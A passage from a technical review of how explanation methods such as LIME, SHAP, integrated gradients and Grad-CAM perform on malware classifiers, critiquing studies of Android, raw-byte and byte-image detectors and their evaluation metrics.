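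In VulDeePecker, many of the highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Warnecke and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted its training data. It also accepts only 50 tokens at a time, so in the buffer overflow example it did not receive most of the line that creates the destination buffer.

### Why LIME came out ahead on Android

The third comparison, *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020), covers LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that return rules instead of scores. Anchor searches for a set of conditions that keeps the verdict the same in most altered copies of an app. LORE trains a small decision tree on such copies and extracts a rule from it. The researchers combined five collections of Android malware with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and described each app by 295 features, mostly API calls and permissions.

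They defined three measures. Stability is the similarity between explanations of the same app from almost identical classifiers. Robustness is the similarity between explanations of apps from the same malware family minus the similarity between explanations of apps from different families. Effectiveness is the share of apps whose label changes when the values of the top-ranked features change.

LIME did best on all three measures, though SHAP was about as good on a few datasets. LIME and SHAP had a stability of around 0.85, while LEMNA's was below 0.4. In one test with 36 families, LIME's robustness was 0.611, SHAP's 0.354 and LEMNA's 0.144. Changing enough of the features LIME ranked highest altered nearly all the labels. LIME took at most 1.6 seconds per app, whereas LORE sometimes took over three minutes.

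Fan and colleagues compared LIME's explanations with human analysts' descriptions of how three malware families behave. For fakeinst, whose apps pose as installers and send expensive text messages, LIME selected the permissions to send messages and to install packages. For svpeng, it selected the permission the malware uses to lock the screen. These matches are encouraging, but they cover only three families, which the researchers selected as illustrations.

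This result does not contradict Warnecke and colleagues' preference for integrated gradients and LRP, because Fan and colleagues tested neither. Most of their classifiers were random forests, which have no gradients and no layers to pass relevance through. They repeated the tests on three other types of classifier, including a neural network, and reported nearly the same ranking, but again only for black-box methods.

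The two groups also define "stability" differently. Warnecke and colleagues ran a method repeatedly on one network, while Fan and colleagues ran it on classifiers with slightly different settings, such as forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. The second test should be harder, since both the method's randomness and the change in the classifier can alter the explanation. Yet SHAP scored about 0.85 on it, compared with 0.411 in the first test on Mimicus+. The type of classifier or the number of altered copies could explain the difference.

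Effectiveness, in contrast, is close to descriptive accuracy, although Fan and colleagues write that Warnecke and colleagues have no equivalent. Both measures involve changing the top-ranked features, but effectiveness is based on whether the classifier's label flips and descriptive accuracy on how far its score falls.

Both studies tested LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, and on this point both rank LIME first, though they disagree about whether SHAP or LEMNA is better. Two independent groups have therefore contradicted the original finding that LEMNA beats LIME, and their agreement is stronger evidence than tests by LEMNA's developers.

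### What a deletion test rewards

Deleting features usually produces off-distribution inputs, which can by itself lower the output. The earlier detector's logit is 1 for packed programs with a short import table, −3 for the impossible combination of packing and a long import table, and 0 for all unpacked programs. For a packed program, deleting the packing feature lowers the logit from 1 to 0, but deleting the short import table lowers it to −3. A method that ranks the import table first would therefore win the deletion test because the deletion creates a program that can't exist.

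Something similar may have happened with Mimicus+. Warnecke and colleagues list the features that integrated gradients most often ranked among the top five for malicious PDF files. One is the average position of the pages, which is above zero in 100.0% of both benign and malicious files. Mimicus+ converts every feature to 0 or 1, so this one is 1 in virtually every file and can't help tell the classes apart.

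The page count's high score makes sense only in comparison with a baseline of zeros, which describes a PDF file without pages. The deletion test sets the page count to 0 and so creates such a file. If the network's output falls, the test counts this in favour of the explanation, even though the page count does not indicate whether a file is malicious.

The deletion test thus uses the same reference point as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. By completeness, that method's scores sum to exactly the drop in output from deleting every feature. A method with a different baseline measures contributions relative to a different input, so it might do worse on this test without being a worse explanation. The match is less exact for DAMD, because the embedding of an opcode that does nothing may not be all zeros.

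The shared reference point can't explain why integrated gradients beat LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP, since those three methods also set removed features to 0. KernelSHAP more likely did worse because it estimates scores from random samples. In the toy detectors, exact SHAP scores with absent calls set to 0 equal those of integrated gradients. On a network with half a million inputs, the estimate can be far from the exact value, and the low overlap between runs suggests that it was. The table's results are therefore evidence against KernelSHAP on large inputs. They don't show how DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP, which use the network's gradients or multipliers, would perform on the same detectors.

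A perfect stability score for a white-box method means little, because the same calculation on the same input always gives the same result. A method that listed an app's permissions in alphabetical order would also score 1.000. Fan and colleagues make this point with an edge detector, which highlights the same outlines in a photograph whatever the classifier does. They added effectiveness as a measure for this reason. The low scores of the black-box methods are informative, though, since an analyst can't rely on a list that changes between runs.

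Redundancy also distorts the results. In the earlier example of ten interchangeable calls, the output stays at 1 until all ten are deleted, so even a perfect ranking scores poorly. This affects all the methods if they are tested on the same programs, but an area of 0.5 on one detector can't be compared with an area of 0.5 on another. It would help to know how a random ranking scores on each detector, as in Guo and colleagues' tests. Without that figure, it is unclear whether KernelSHAP's 0.966 on DAMD is better than chance.

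Finally, the test uses only the order of the features. The detector that needs both calls stops flagging the program if either one is deleted. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore do as well on the test as scores of 1 and 0, although the second pair wrongly gives one of the calls no importance.

None of these tests measures how well the explanation methods resist attackers. Warnecke and colleagues conclude from earlier research that attackers can manipulate the explanations of all six methods, although the threat is hard to assess for programs.

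### Retraining and randomising the network

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with off-distribution inputs. Researchers delete the top-ranked features from every training and test example, then train a new network on the altered data so that inputs with deleted features resemble those it was trained on. If the new network's accuracy falls, the deleted features must have contained information that the remaining ones lack.

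Retraining, however, tests whether an explanation is true to the data rather than to the model, because the new network may use different features from the original. Suppose a detector recognises packed programs entirely by their import table. If researchers delete the import table and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise packing from section names and entropy, and its accuracy may barely fall. The test would then count a correct explanation of the original detector as a failure. This will happen often with programs, since packing changes so many features at once.

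The deletions can also reveal the label. If a method tends to select different features in malicious files than in benign ones, the new network can learn to tell the classes apart by which features are missing.

Retraining is also slow. Testing six methods at five levels of deletion requires training 30 new networks. MalConv took ten days to train in the comparison on EMBER's files described earlier, so the same test on MalConv would take 300 days on comparable hardware.

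Another check, by Adebayo and colleagues, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the explanation again, without deleting any features. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on anything the network learned. Fan and colleagues report that some widely used methods for images were insensitive to both the weights and the training data.

Sarpong and Commey list plain gradients, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and LRP among the methods that pass, while guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients for image networks, fails. They caution that such results apply to a particular implementation on a particular dataset. Published results for images are therefore only a rough guide to how the methods would perform on a network like Drebin+.

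Passing the check is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since an explanation can change when the weights do and still be wrong. When the features are permissions and API calls, gradient-times-input gives a score of 0 to any feature the app lacks, whatever the weights are. Explanations of a trained and a random network will therefore share some features because both draw on the short list of features the app has. A fair check would compare the rankings only within that list.

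Neither Fan and colleagues nor Warnecke and colleagues randomised their classifiers, although the subtitle of Fan and colleagues' paper includes the words "sanity checks". Randomisation would be easy to add to either comparison because it requires no new training.

### A newer comparison on network alerts

In a more recent security study, *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) included DeepLIFT, which the three earlier groups left out. They trained and tested a recurrent network on 20,000 groups of alerts from a university's network monitoring to decide which alerts deserve an analyst's attention. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepExplainer, the SHAP software's version of DeepSHAP, and report that DeepLIFT consistently did best in faithfulness, simplicity, robustness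 and agreement with experts.

This result is a reason to include DeepLIFT in future malware tests, especially on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates like this one, where it can differ from integrated gradients. But the alerts are very different from programs. Each group of alerts has a few dozen named attributes, such as the number of alerts and the port, whereas a DAMD input has up to half a million opcodes.

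Their measure of agreement with experts also differs from a deletion test. Analysts at the university named five features they consider important, including how often the rule behind an alert fires per day, and the researchers checked whether the explanations ranked these features highly. Agreement makes an explanation more convincing to the analysts. But if the network had learned to rely on something else, such as a quirk of the training data, an accurate explanation would score low on this measure and an inaccurate one could score high.

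## Case studies of classifiers that read raw bytes or byte images

None of the systems in those comparisons reads a program's raw bytes. The evidence on networks that do comes mainly from case studies, in which researchers explain a few classifications and then check what the highest-scoring bytes are.

Raff and colleagues included a small case study when they introduced MalConv. They adapted class activation mapping, the method from which Grad-CAM descends. MalConv's max-pooling keeps one 500-byte window for each of its 128 filters, so the method marks at most 128 windows per file. They ran it on 224 programs and used a parser to identify which part of the file each window came from. The PE header accounted for 61% of the windows that counted towards "malicious" and 58% of those that counted towards "benign". Code sections accounted for 13% and 15%. The header's share is far larger than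 its size would suggest, since it usually fills only the first few windows of a file.

The section UPX1, which holds packed data, appeared 697 times on the malicious side and 596 times on the benign side. Raff and colleagues took this as a sign that MalConv may not simply equate packing with malware, but the counts are hard to interpret. The 224 files, with 128 windows each, can supply only 28,672 windows, yet the two sides add up to 45,522. Many windows must therefore have been counted more than once, probably for both classes. If so, similar totals are weak evidence of whether a packed section makes MalConv more likely to classify a file as malicious or benign.

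### Integrated gradients on MalConv

Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Anderson and Roth's trained version of MalConv, which reads 1 MB instead of 2 MB. They wanted a baseline that had low entropy and that the network scored near zero. A file full of zero bytes failed the second condition because the network gave it a malware score of 20%. An empty file, which MalConv receives as nothing but padding symbols, met both conditions. Integrated gradients gave each byte eight scores, one per embedding dimension, and the researchers averaged them. Averaging gives the bytes the same ranking and signs as summing would.

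In the malware sample the researchers show, bytes throughout the DOS header received scores, some towards "malicious" and some towards "benign", although Windows ignores all but two of that header's fields. They also added up the scores for each part of the file, and the COFF and optional headers outweighed everything else, including the code in .text. They conclude that MalConv may have learned a spurious correlation between the form of a file's headers and its label.

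The paper contradicts itself about the code section, .text. The abstract says that MalConv learns nothing meaningful from the data and text sections, but the body says that .text has a large impact on the classification. The second claim agrees better with Raff and colleagues' counts, in which code played a clear part, though a smaller one than the header.

The scores in the DOS header are also weaker evidence than they appear. As Demetrio and colleagues point out, most of these bytes are the same in every Windows program, so they can't help separate malicious programs from benign ones. But the baseline was an empty file, and every byte differs from that, including the "MZ" at the start. Integrated gradients explains the output's rise from almost nothing to its final value, and bytes that all programs share can contribute to that rise. The page count in Warnecke and colleagues' PDF detector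 got its high score in the same way. If the baseline had been another Windows program, every byte that matched it at the same position would have scored zero.

Demetrio and colleagues then altered only DOS-header bytes that Windows ignores in 60 malicious programs, and the network classified 52 of them as benign. Its output can therefore depend on bytes that have no effect on the program. The experiment doesn't prove that the original verdicts rested on those bytes, because the researchers chose the new values to change the verdict. Other groups had already changed MalConv's verdicts by adding bytes at the end of a file, where the original had no bytes to score.

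MalConv's design may explain why bytes in the DOS header can influence its output. Its first 500-byte window normally contains the DOS header and much of the PE header. Each filter sums weighted contributions from all 500 bytes, so unusual values in the DOS header can offset informative values in the PE header, even if the network learned nothing from the DOS header during training.

A network can read headers without relying on the bytes that Windows ignores. *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017) describes a recurrent network with attention, a mechanism that weights each input position by how much the network draws on it. The only DOS header bytes among the 70 with the highest average weights were the first and last, which belong to the two entries that Windows still needs. This result is only loosely comparable with that of Demetrio and colleagues,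 because attention weights have no sign or baseline, and these are averages over the whole training set, not explanations of single verdicts.

### GradientSHAP on a deeper network

A second 2019 study, Coull and Gardner's *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about byte-reading networks. It examined a network at the security company FireEye that reads the first 100 KB of a file. The network has five convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. The filters in the first layer cover 11 bytes, and the later layers combine their responses into larger patterns.

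The researchers trained three versions of this network. The first was trained on 7.27 million files, half of them malicious. The second was trained on 15.62 million files, 20% of them malicious. The third was trained on the same files as the second, but with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

Coull and Gardner began by finding the bytes that most strongly activated the first layer's filters and disassembling them. Many filters responded to the names of imported functions, and others to common instruction sequences, such as those that prepare a function call. In the version with dropout, one filter responded only to the string "Directory". This analysis shows what a filter detects but not whether the classifier's verdict depends on it.

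They used GradientSHAP on six files from the ransomware families WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit. The baselines came from a set of 4,000 programs, half of them malicious, and they averaged each explanation over 1,000 random draws. Like Demetrio and colleagues, they computed scores on the embeddings, but summed the scores across the ten dimensions instead of averaging them. They then joined neighbouring bytes into segments and matched the high-scoring segments to the parsed and disassembled file.

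Several of these segments correspond to features that experts choose by hand:

- A checksum of zero in the optional header pushed two of the three versions towards "malicious". A zero checksum is harmless in itself, but a large fraction of malware has an incorrect one.
- The lack of a security directory, the entry that points to a digital signature, also affected the score.
- Import names such as CreateServiceA and InternetOpenUrlA received high scores, as did the import and export tables of a second program embedded in the first.
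- The Rich header pushed the score towards "benign". Microsoft's linker, the tool that assembles the finished program file, writes this block of data and encrypts it.

The missing security directory shows an advantage of using real programs as baselines. Some of the 4,000 programs are presumably signed, so the absence of a signature is a difference that can receive a score. With an unsigned baseline, that score would have been zero, as in the earlier example of the unsigned program.

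The result for the Rich header puzzled Coull and Gardner at first, because the header's encrypted contents look random. They suspect that the network detects only whether the header is present, from the fixed text that follows it. Programs with a Rich header are built with Microsoft's tools, whereas a fair amount of malware is built with others, such as Delphi. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by comparing the network's response to different header contents with its response to a missing header.

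In the version trained with dropout, the checksum instead pushed the score towards "benign". Coull and Gardner say this version checks for a nonzero checksum. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) attributes sign reversals to changes in the data distribution, but that can't explain this one, because Coull and Gardner used the same 4,000 programs for all three versions.

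The reversal could reflect a real difference between the networks, but the paper's interpretation of it needs more support. The published charts all describe one file, the WannaCry worm. If that file's checksum is zero, a negative score means that the zero lowers this version's output. It does not show that the network treats a non-zero checksum as a sign that a file is benign. This version was also the least accurate of the three, with an AUC of 0.87 on 16.55 million files from the summer of 2018, compared with 0.98 for the version trained on the smallest dataset and 0.96 for the one trained on 15.62 million files without dropout.

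### From byte scores to segments and sections

A list of 100,000 byte scores is too long to interpret, so both studies grouped the scores. The grouping rule affects which part of a program appears to matter. Demetrio and colleagues added up the scores within each part of the file, while Coull and Gardner started a new segment wherever the sign of the scores changed. For example, if five neighbouring bytes in the same part of the file score +0.02, +0.03, −0.01, +0.04 and +0.01, the first rule combines them into a total of +0.09. The second gives three segments with scores of +0.05, −0.01 and +0.05.

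Suppose that a program's zero checksum scores +0.30, its Rich header scores −0.25 and its 50,000 bytes of code score +0.20 in total. If the checksum and the Rich header both count as part of the headers, the headers score +0.05 under the first rule, so the code looks four times as important. The second rule keeps the checksum and the Rich header separate, and both rank above the code by magnitude.

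The second rule may understate the code's contribution even more. If a tenth of the code's bytes have slightly negative scores and are scattered among the positive ones, the rule splits the code into thousands of segments, each with a score close to zero. An analyst who looks only at the largest segments would conclude that the code played no part, although it contributed +0.20. Coull and Gardner report that the instruction sequences they found in the first layer no longer appeared in the GradientSHAP results. They conclude that the deeper layers had learned more meaningful features, but their grouping rule may have hidden the instructions.

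Borders based on signs are also unstable. In the five-byte example, if another set of random draws changes the third score from −0.01 to +0.01, the three segments merge into one with a score of +0.11. Borders based on the file format don't move, but positive and negative scores within each section cancel. Reporting each section's positive and negative totals separately would avoid both problems. The headers in the example above would then have totals of +0.30 and −0.25, and the code's contribution would be visible whether or not its signs alternate.

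### Why the two studies disagree

Coull and Gardner describe their results as a stark contrast to those of Demetrio and colleagues. MalConv's features seemed to be mostly devoid of meaning, while their own network had learned features like those that experts design. They attribute the difference to the depth of their network and the amount of training data. But the studies also differ in almost every other respect:

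| | Demetrio and colleagues | Coull and Gardner |
|---|---|---|
| Network | MalConv, with global max-pooling | Five convolutional layers, each with pooling |
| Input | First 1 MB | First 100 KB |
| Training data | EMBER's files | 7.27 or 15.62 million files |
| Method | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
| Baseline | Empty file | 4,000 real programs |
| Groups of bytes | Parts of the file | Runs of bytes with the same sign |

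The two studies contradict each other only partly, as Coull and Gardner say in their presentation slides. The checksum and the pointer to the signature are in the optional header, one of the two parts that scored highest on MalConv. Coull and Gardner also mention the timestamp, section names and a .data section that takes up over ten times as much space in memory as in the file. This information is in the headers too. Both studies therefore found that headers strongly influence the verdict. Demetrio and colleagues consider this a flaw because the malicious content is usually elsewhere, while Coull and Gardner consider it a success because experts use the same fields.

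Which of them is right depends on the field and on the programs the detector will scan. A missing signature is informative to an analyst because a signature identifies the publisher. A zero checksum is useful only if benign programs rarely have one. An explanation can't show whether that is the case, but the false-alarm rate on benign programs with zero checksums could help show whether the detector can rely on it.

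Two differences remain. Coull and Gardner found influential content outside the headers, such as import names and the embedded program, and they don't report an effect from the ignored bytes of the DOS header. The baselines may entirely explain the second difference. If nearly all of the 4,000 programs have the same DOS header as the file being explained, GradientSHAP must give those bytes scores near zero, even if the network would respond strongly to a change in them. With an empty file as the baseline, the same bytes can receive large scores.

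The networks also differ in how they pool. MalConv's max-pooling lets the gradient through to only one window per filter at each point on the line from the baseline to the input, so at most 128 of its roughly 2,100 windows can receive credit at that point. The five-layer network pools within small neighbourhoods, which keeps responses from all over the input and could explain why Coull and Gardner found influential bytes throughout the file. Their shorter input and grouping rule could also have contributed.

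Some of these causes could be separated without training new models. Running GradientSHAP on MalConv with real programs as baselines, and integrated gradients on the five-layer network with an empty file as the baseline, would show how much of the difference comes from the explanation method. Applying both grouping rules to the same scores would be even easier. Separating the effects of architecture and training data would require training both networks on the same files.

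### Programs as grey images

Another group of classifiers converts a program into a picture and passes it to an image network. The conversion, which Nataraj and colleagues introduced in 2011, treats each byte as a grey pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and fills the picture row by row. With a width of *W* pixels, the byte at position *p* goes to

row = ⌊*p*/*W*⌋, column = *p* mod *W*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod gives the remainder.

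Bytes that are adjacent in the file are also side by side in the image, except where a row ends. Vertical neighbours are as many bytes apart as the image is wide. Byte 1,000 sits vertically between bytes 744 and 1,256 if the width is 256, but between bytes 488 and 1,512 if it is 512. The program is the same in both cases, and nothing in it connects these bytes. Many studies choose the width by file size, so a few extra bytes can push a program over a size threshold and give almost all of its bytes new vertical neighbours.

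An image filter treats the pixels above and below as related. In an image 256 pixels wide, a three-by-three filter centred on byte 1,000 reads bytes 743–745, 999–1,001 and 1,255–1,257. Raff and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to applying a filter with large gaps to the original byte sequence. When they tried filters with gaps in MalConv, performance got worse.

Image networks usually need a fixed picture size, and resizing mixes byte values. For example, averaging 232, the opcode for calling a function, with 0 gives 116, the ASCII code for the letter "t".

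These problems also affect explanations. A highlighted square of ten by ten pixels covers ten separate passages of ten bytes, each starting one image row after the last, rather than a single passage of 100 bytes. A tall, narrow patch may look like a single object but cover parts of the import table, the code and an icon.

Lin and Chang (2021), in *Towards Interpretable Ensemble Learning for Image-based Malware Detection*, explained image classifiers with deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP that redistributes relevance by approximating each neuron with a linear function. They used Malimg, a dataset of 9,339 malware images from 25 families. Malimg doesn't include the programs themselves, so nobody can trace a heat map back to a file section.

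Lin and Chang admit that it is hard to judge by eye which heat map of such a picture is best. They still consider their own method and gradient-times-input more correct than the alternatives, because the heat maps have a texture similar to the malware picture's. This is a poor criterion, because gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so its heat maps tend to resemble the picture whatever the network has learned. The edge detector that Fan and colleagues warn about would also meet this criterion.

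### Heat maps of packed programs

In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti (2025) examined how packing malware affects an image classifier and its explanations. They collected programs from 15 malware families and trained a convolutional network to tell the families apart. The dataset had no benign programs, so the explanations concern why the network assigns a file to one family rather than another.

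They made two altered versions of the collection. One consisted of programs packed with UPX, which worked for 25% of the samples. For the other, a tool replaced individual instructions with equivalent ones, which worked for 83%. Replacing instructions hardly mattered, but packing did. (The F1 score combines precision, the share of a family's predicted members that really belong to it, with the share of actual members that the network finds.)

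| Training data | F1, original files | F1, replaced instructions | F1, packed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files only | 87.8% | 84.7% | 35.7% |
| With altered files added | 87.7% | 85.2% | 51.1% |

Brosolo and colleagues write that adding altered files to the training data improved accuracy on packed malware by about 30%, but their table shows smaller gains of 15.4 points in F1 and 24 points in precision. The network still performed far worse on packed programs than on the originals.

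They explained the classifications with SHAP on groups of pixels, a variant of Grad-CAM called HiResCAM, and occlusion maps, which show how the output changes when each area is covered. They also averaged the maps within each family. For many families, the network relied on the top of the image, where the PE header is, and often on the bottom as well. For the Debris family, the important area was an empty stretch just after the header, found only in that family. For Lamer, a label Kaspersky applies to malware that uses similar techniques, the maps had no common pattern, even though the network classified it fairly well.

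Brosolo and colleagues find the focus on the header reassuring because human analysts look there too, while Demetrio and colleagues treat the same kind of result as a defect. A bright area at the top of the picture doesn't show which field the network uses, so it isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

The test with replaced instructions is more informative because it directly shows how the network responds to a change that real programs can undergo, which avoids the problem of off-distribution inputs. The heat maps stayed much the same and F1 fell by only about three points, so the network evidently depends little on the exact instructions. But the two test sets did not contain exactly the same programs, because the tool failed on some of them.

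In packed programs, the highlighted areas moved from the top of the image towards the bottom. Brosolo and colleagues attribute this to the overlay, the data attached after a program's last section. UPX compresses the sections but copies the overlay unchanged, so the network might be relying on the only part it still recognises.

That may be true, but the overlay also takes up more of the picture after packing. Suppose a program has 400 KB of sections and 100 KB of overlay, and UPX compresses the sections to 150 KB. The overlay then grows from the bottom 20% of the picture to the bottom 40%, so even a method that highlighted areas at random would highlight more of the overlay. The network also misclassified many of the packed programs, and in those cases a heat map of the predicted family explains a mistake. Separate maps for correct and incorrect predictions would help show whether the overlay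 lets the network recognise a family.

### Tracing heat maps back to sections

Brosolo and colleagues leave connecting bright areas with code to future work. De Jonge (2026) attempts a coarser version of this in a TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*. De Jonge trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 10,010 files in 14 equally large classes, two of them benign. The files included Windows programs and Linux programs in ELF format. The malware samples were "neutered", meaning that they no longer functioned. The network classified 99.93% of the test files correctly.

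De Jonge explained every test file with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. He stretched each heat map back to the picture's original size and averaged it across each row, which gave one value per row. A section that starts at byte *o* and is *s* bytes long covers rows ⌊*o*/*W*⌋ to ⌊(*o* + *s*)/*W*⌋, and its score is the average over those rows. Among Windows programs, all three methods gave their highest average scores to .rdata, .data and .eh_frame, and lower ones to the code in .text:

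| Section | Contents | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .rdata | Constants and text | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| .eh_frame | Data for handling errors | 0.685 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
| .data | Variables with initial values | 0.634 | 0.532 | 0.410 |
| .text | Code | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.317 |

He then blacked out the highest-ranked sections for each class and reran the network. Accuracy fell to 62.9% without the section SHAP ranked first and to 77.0% without the one Grad-CAM ranked first. When he blacked out the top three sections, accuracy was below 50% for all three methods. Blacking out random sections did less damage, and filling the sections with noise instead of black gave similar results. These controls make the test more convincing than a deletion test without a random ranking, such as the one by Warnecke and colleagues.

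The random ranking may be too easy to beat, though, because many sections are tiny, especially in ELF files, where some are only a few bytes long. Blacking those out changes almost nothing. De Jonge checked for this and found that section size correlated only weakly with the scores (0.125 at most). A stricter control would black out random areas of the same size as the top-ranked sections.

The methods were worse at identifying unimportant sections. When de Jonge blacked out the three sections that Grad-CAM ranked lowest, accuracy fell to 64.3%, about eight percentage points lower than with three random sections. A low Grad-CAM score therefore doesn't reliably mean that a section is unimportant. But Grad-CAM was much faster, taking 35 seconds for the whole test set, while SHAP and LIME took about half an hour each.

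In the thesis, the .eh_frame section has a high score. Compilers generate this section automatically, so its contents depend more on the tools that built a program than on what the program does. De Jonge suggests that the network may recognise classes by their compiler, which would be a dataset artefact.

Grad-CAM's low resolution could also explain the score of .eh_frame. The last layer of ResNet-18 divides the picture into a seven-by-seven grid, so each row of a Grad-CAM map covers a seventh of the file, or about 150 KB of a 1 MB program. Sections that lie close together must therefore get similar scores. In many programs built with the compiler GCC, .eh_frame comes right after .rdata, so its score could come from .rdata. The effect was strong for ELF files, where Grad-CAM gave four adjacent entries in the ranking scores between 0.531 and 0.535, and SHAP gave the same four exactly 0.159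 each. De Jonge acknowledges that scores spread from one row into another. Blacking out only .eh_frame in every file that contains it would show whether the network uses it.

De Jonge counted the PE header as a section of its own, but it isn't among the ten sections, out of only 11, that Grad-CAM ranked highest for Windows programs. The other studies found the opposite. The header may be too small to stand out, since it often fills less than one row of the resized image. The dataset may also be unusual. Real malware comes from many compilers and packers that add their own section names, so a list of only 11 suggests that the same tools produced most of these files. Their headers would then be similar and of little use for telling the classes apart. The dataset is private, so this is hard to check.

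### Byte transformers

Newer detectors apply transformers to raw bytes, which complicates attribution further. A transformer's attention layers multiply weights by values, and both depend on the input. DeepLIFT and LRP need special rules for such products, as they do for MalConv's gates.

*Bytes to Threats* describes MalwareFormer, a detector that starts from a network trained on the bytes of image files and reads the first 50,000 bytes of a program. The paper contains no attribution scores, but it compares the detector's errors at different levels of entropy, which can indicate what a network has learned. MalwareFormer raised false alarms on 1.94% of benign files overall. Among files with the highest entropy, between 7 and the maximum of 8 bits per byte, it raised false alarms on 14.24% of benign files and missed only 0.08% of malware. The researchers conclude that it associates very high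 entropy, which is typical of packed or encrypted content, with malware.

The published error rates imply that only about 300 of the 5,011 test files in this range were benign. If the training data had similar proportions, the association was largely correct in this range, and learning finer distinctions would have done little to reduce the network's training error. The 14.24% false-positive rate represents only about 43 false alarms, so the exact rate is uncertain.

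A heat map might not have revealed this pattern. Entropy is a property of a whole stretch of bytes, so an attribution method would have to spread the credit over thousands of them, and none would stand out. Comparing error rates revealed the pattern without any explanation method, but the comparison applies to a group of files, so a developer can't use it to determine whether high entropy caused the false alarm on a particular program.

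## Case studies on API calls, byte n-grams, opcodes and program graphs

Permissions, API calls and opcodes have readable names, but these names can mislead an analyst. If "send text message" ranks highest in an explanation, the analyst may assume that the program sends text messages, although the classifier's input shows only that the name occurs somewhere in the program.

### Permissions and API calls

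Most research on explaining malware classifiers concerns Android, as Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024). In an early example, *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018), Melis, Maiorca and colleagues wanted to explain non-linear models the way Drebin explained its linear one. They used gradient-times-input because plain gradients gave high scores to many features that the app lacked. They then scaled the scores so that their absolute values add up to 100% for each app.

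Melis and colleagues explained three classifiers trained on Drebin's features: a linear support vector machine (SVM), an SVM with a curved boundary between the classes, and a random forest. None of them is a neural network, so the results are better evidence about the features than about networks. To get gradients for the forest, they trained an SVM to imitate it and explained that SVM instead. The two models gave the same label to over 99% of test apps. But only 4.4% of the apps in the dataset are malicious, so if all the disagreements were on malicious apps, the two models could differ on up to a fifth of the malware.

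The following are four of the ten features that ranked highest in the linear SVM's explanation of a malicious app from the SmsWatcher family:

| Feature | Score | Share of benign apps | Share of malicious apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | +10.94% | 3.19% | 53.89% |
| A component named SMSForwarder | +9.72% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| Appearing in the app launcher | −6.26% | 96.42% | 93.56% |
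| Permission to receive text messages | −4.82% | 2.43% | 38.36% |

The first score is easy to accept, but the other three need care. The component's full name includes the developer's own package name, and 0.04% of the malware is about two apps, so the component's score means the SVM has learned to recognise a particular program. Melis and colleagues reasonably regard such names as a signature of the family, but a developer can rename a component without changing what it does.

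The launcher entry appears in nearly every app, so it can hardly help distinguish the classes, yet it ranks above the permission to receive messages. Warnecke and colleagues later found the same entry among the top features for benign apps in Drebin+.

The permission to receive messages is about 16 times as common in malware as in benign apps, but its score points towards "benign". The SVM gives a related feature, listening for incoming messages, a score of +8.13%, and the permission's negative weight probably corrects for the overlap between the two. An analyst who read only the permission's score would wrongly take it as a sign of a benign app.

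In another example from Melis and colleagues, the linear SVM flagged a benign app and the forest did not. They explain that the SVM treats almost all of the top features as malicious, while the forest gives several of them negative scores. However, three of the SVM's ten top features have negative scores, compared with four of the forest's. The forest's ten scores also add up to +16.5%, which points towards "malicious" although the forest classified the app as benign. Because gradient-times-input doesn't satisfy completeness, its top scores need not account for the verdict. The printed outputs also contradict both verdicts under the paper's decision rule, which counts 0 or more as malware. They are −0.17 for the SVM and +0.10 for the imitation of the forest.

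In *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs*, Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2024) tried to make explanations clearer by restricting the classifier's input. They argue that API calls reveal an app's behaviour more directly than permissions or opcodes do. Their system extracts a graph of the function calls in an app's code and keeps only calls to 11 Android packages, which cover areas such as location, accounts and telephony. It then selects 20 calls per app with TF-IDF, a measure that favours terms common in one document but rare in others, and represents each call by 25 numbers. A convolutional network classifies the app from these 500 numbers. SHAP scores each number, and the system adds up the 25 scores for each call.

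The dataset contained 48,372 apps, and the network classified 87% of the test apps correctly. Soi and colleagues mention another network that takes app code as an image and reached 95%, but they consider its heat maps much harder to interpret.

Their most convincing explanations concern LockerPin, ransomware that locks a phone and changes its PIN. The call resetPassword was among the five highest-scoring calls in each of three LockerPin samples, and lockNow was among them in two. If SHAP had ranked the 20 calls at random, a given call would appear in all three top-five lists once in 64 cases. But a call that opens a file bundled with the app, a harmless operation, also appeared in all three. The same call ranked first for an unrelated spyware app. Like the GoldDream samples, the LockerPin samples belong to one family and probably share code.

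Much of the clarity comes from the restricted input. Soi and colleagues compared their system with Xmal, which uses both permissions and API calls and takes its scores from an attention mechanism. For a LockerPin sample, the only relevant feature Xmal listed was the permission to keep the phone awake. Xmal's input contains no feature related to locking, so no attribution method could have found one.

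Some of the scores may reflect an app's age. In Soi and colleagues' yearly counts, about 93% of the malicious apps date from 2015 or earlier, while about two thirds of the benign ones are from 2016 or later. The functions available to developers changed over this period, so a call can indicate malware simply because it is old. When Soi and colleagues balanced the classes within each year, the detector's performance on newer apps declined as before. They take this as evidence that the network had not just learned the dates, but they did not repeat the explanations on the balanced data.

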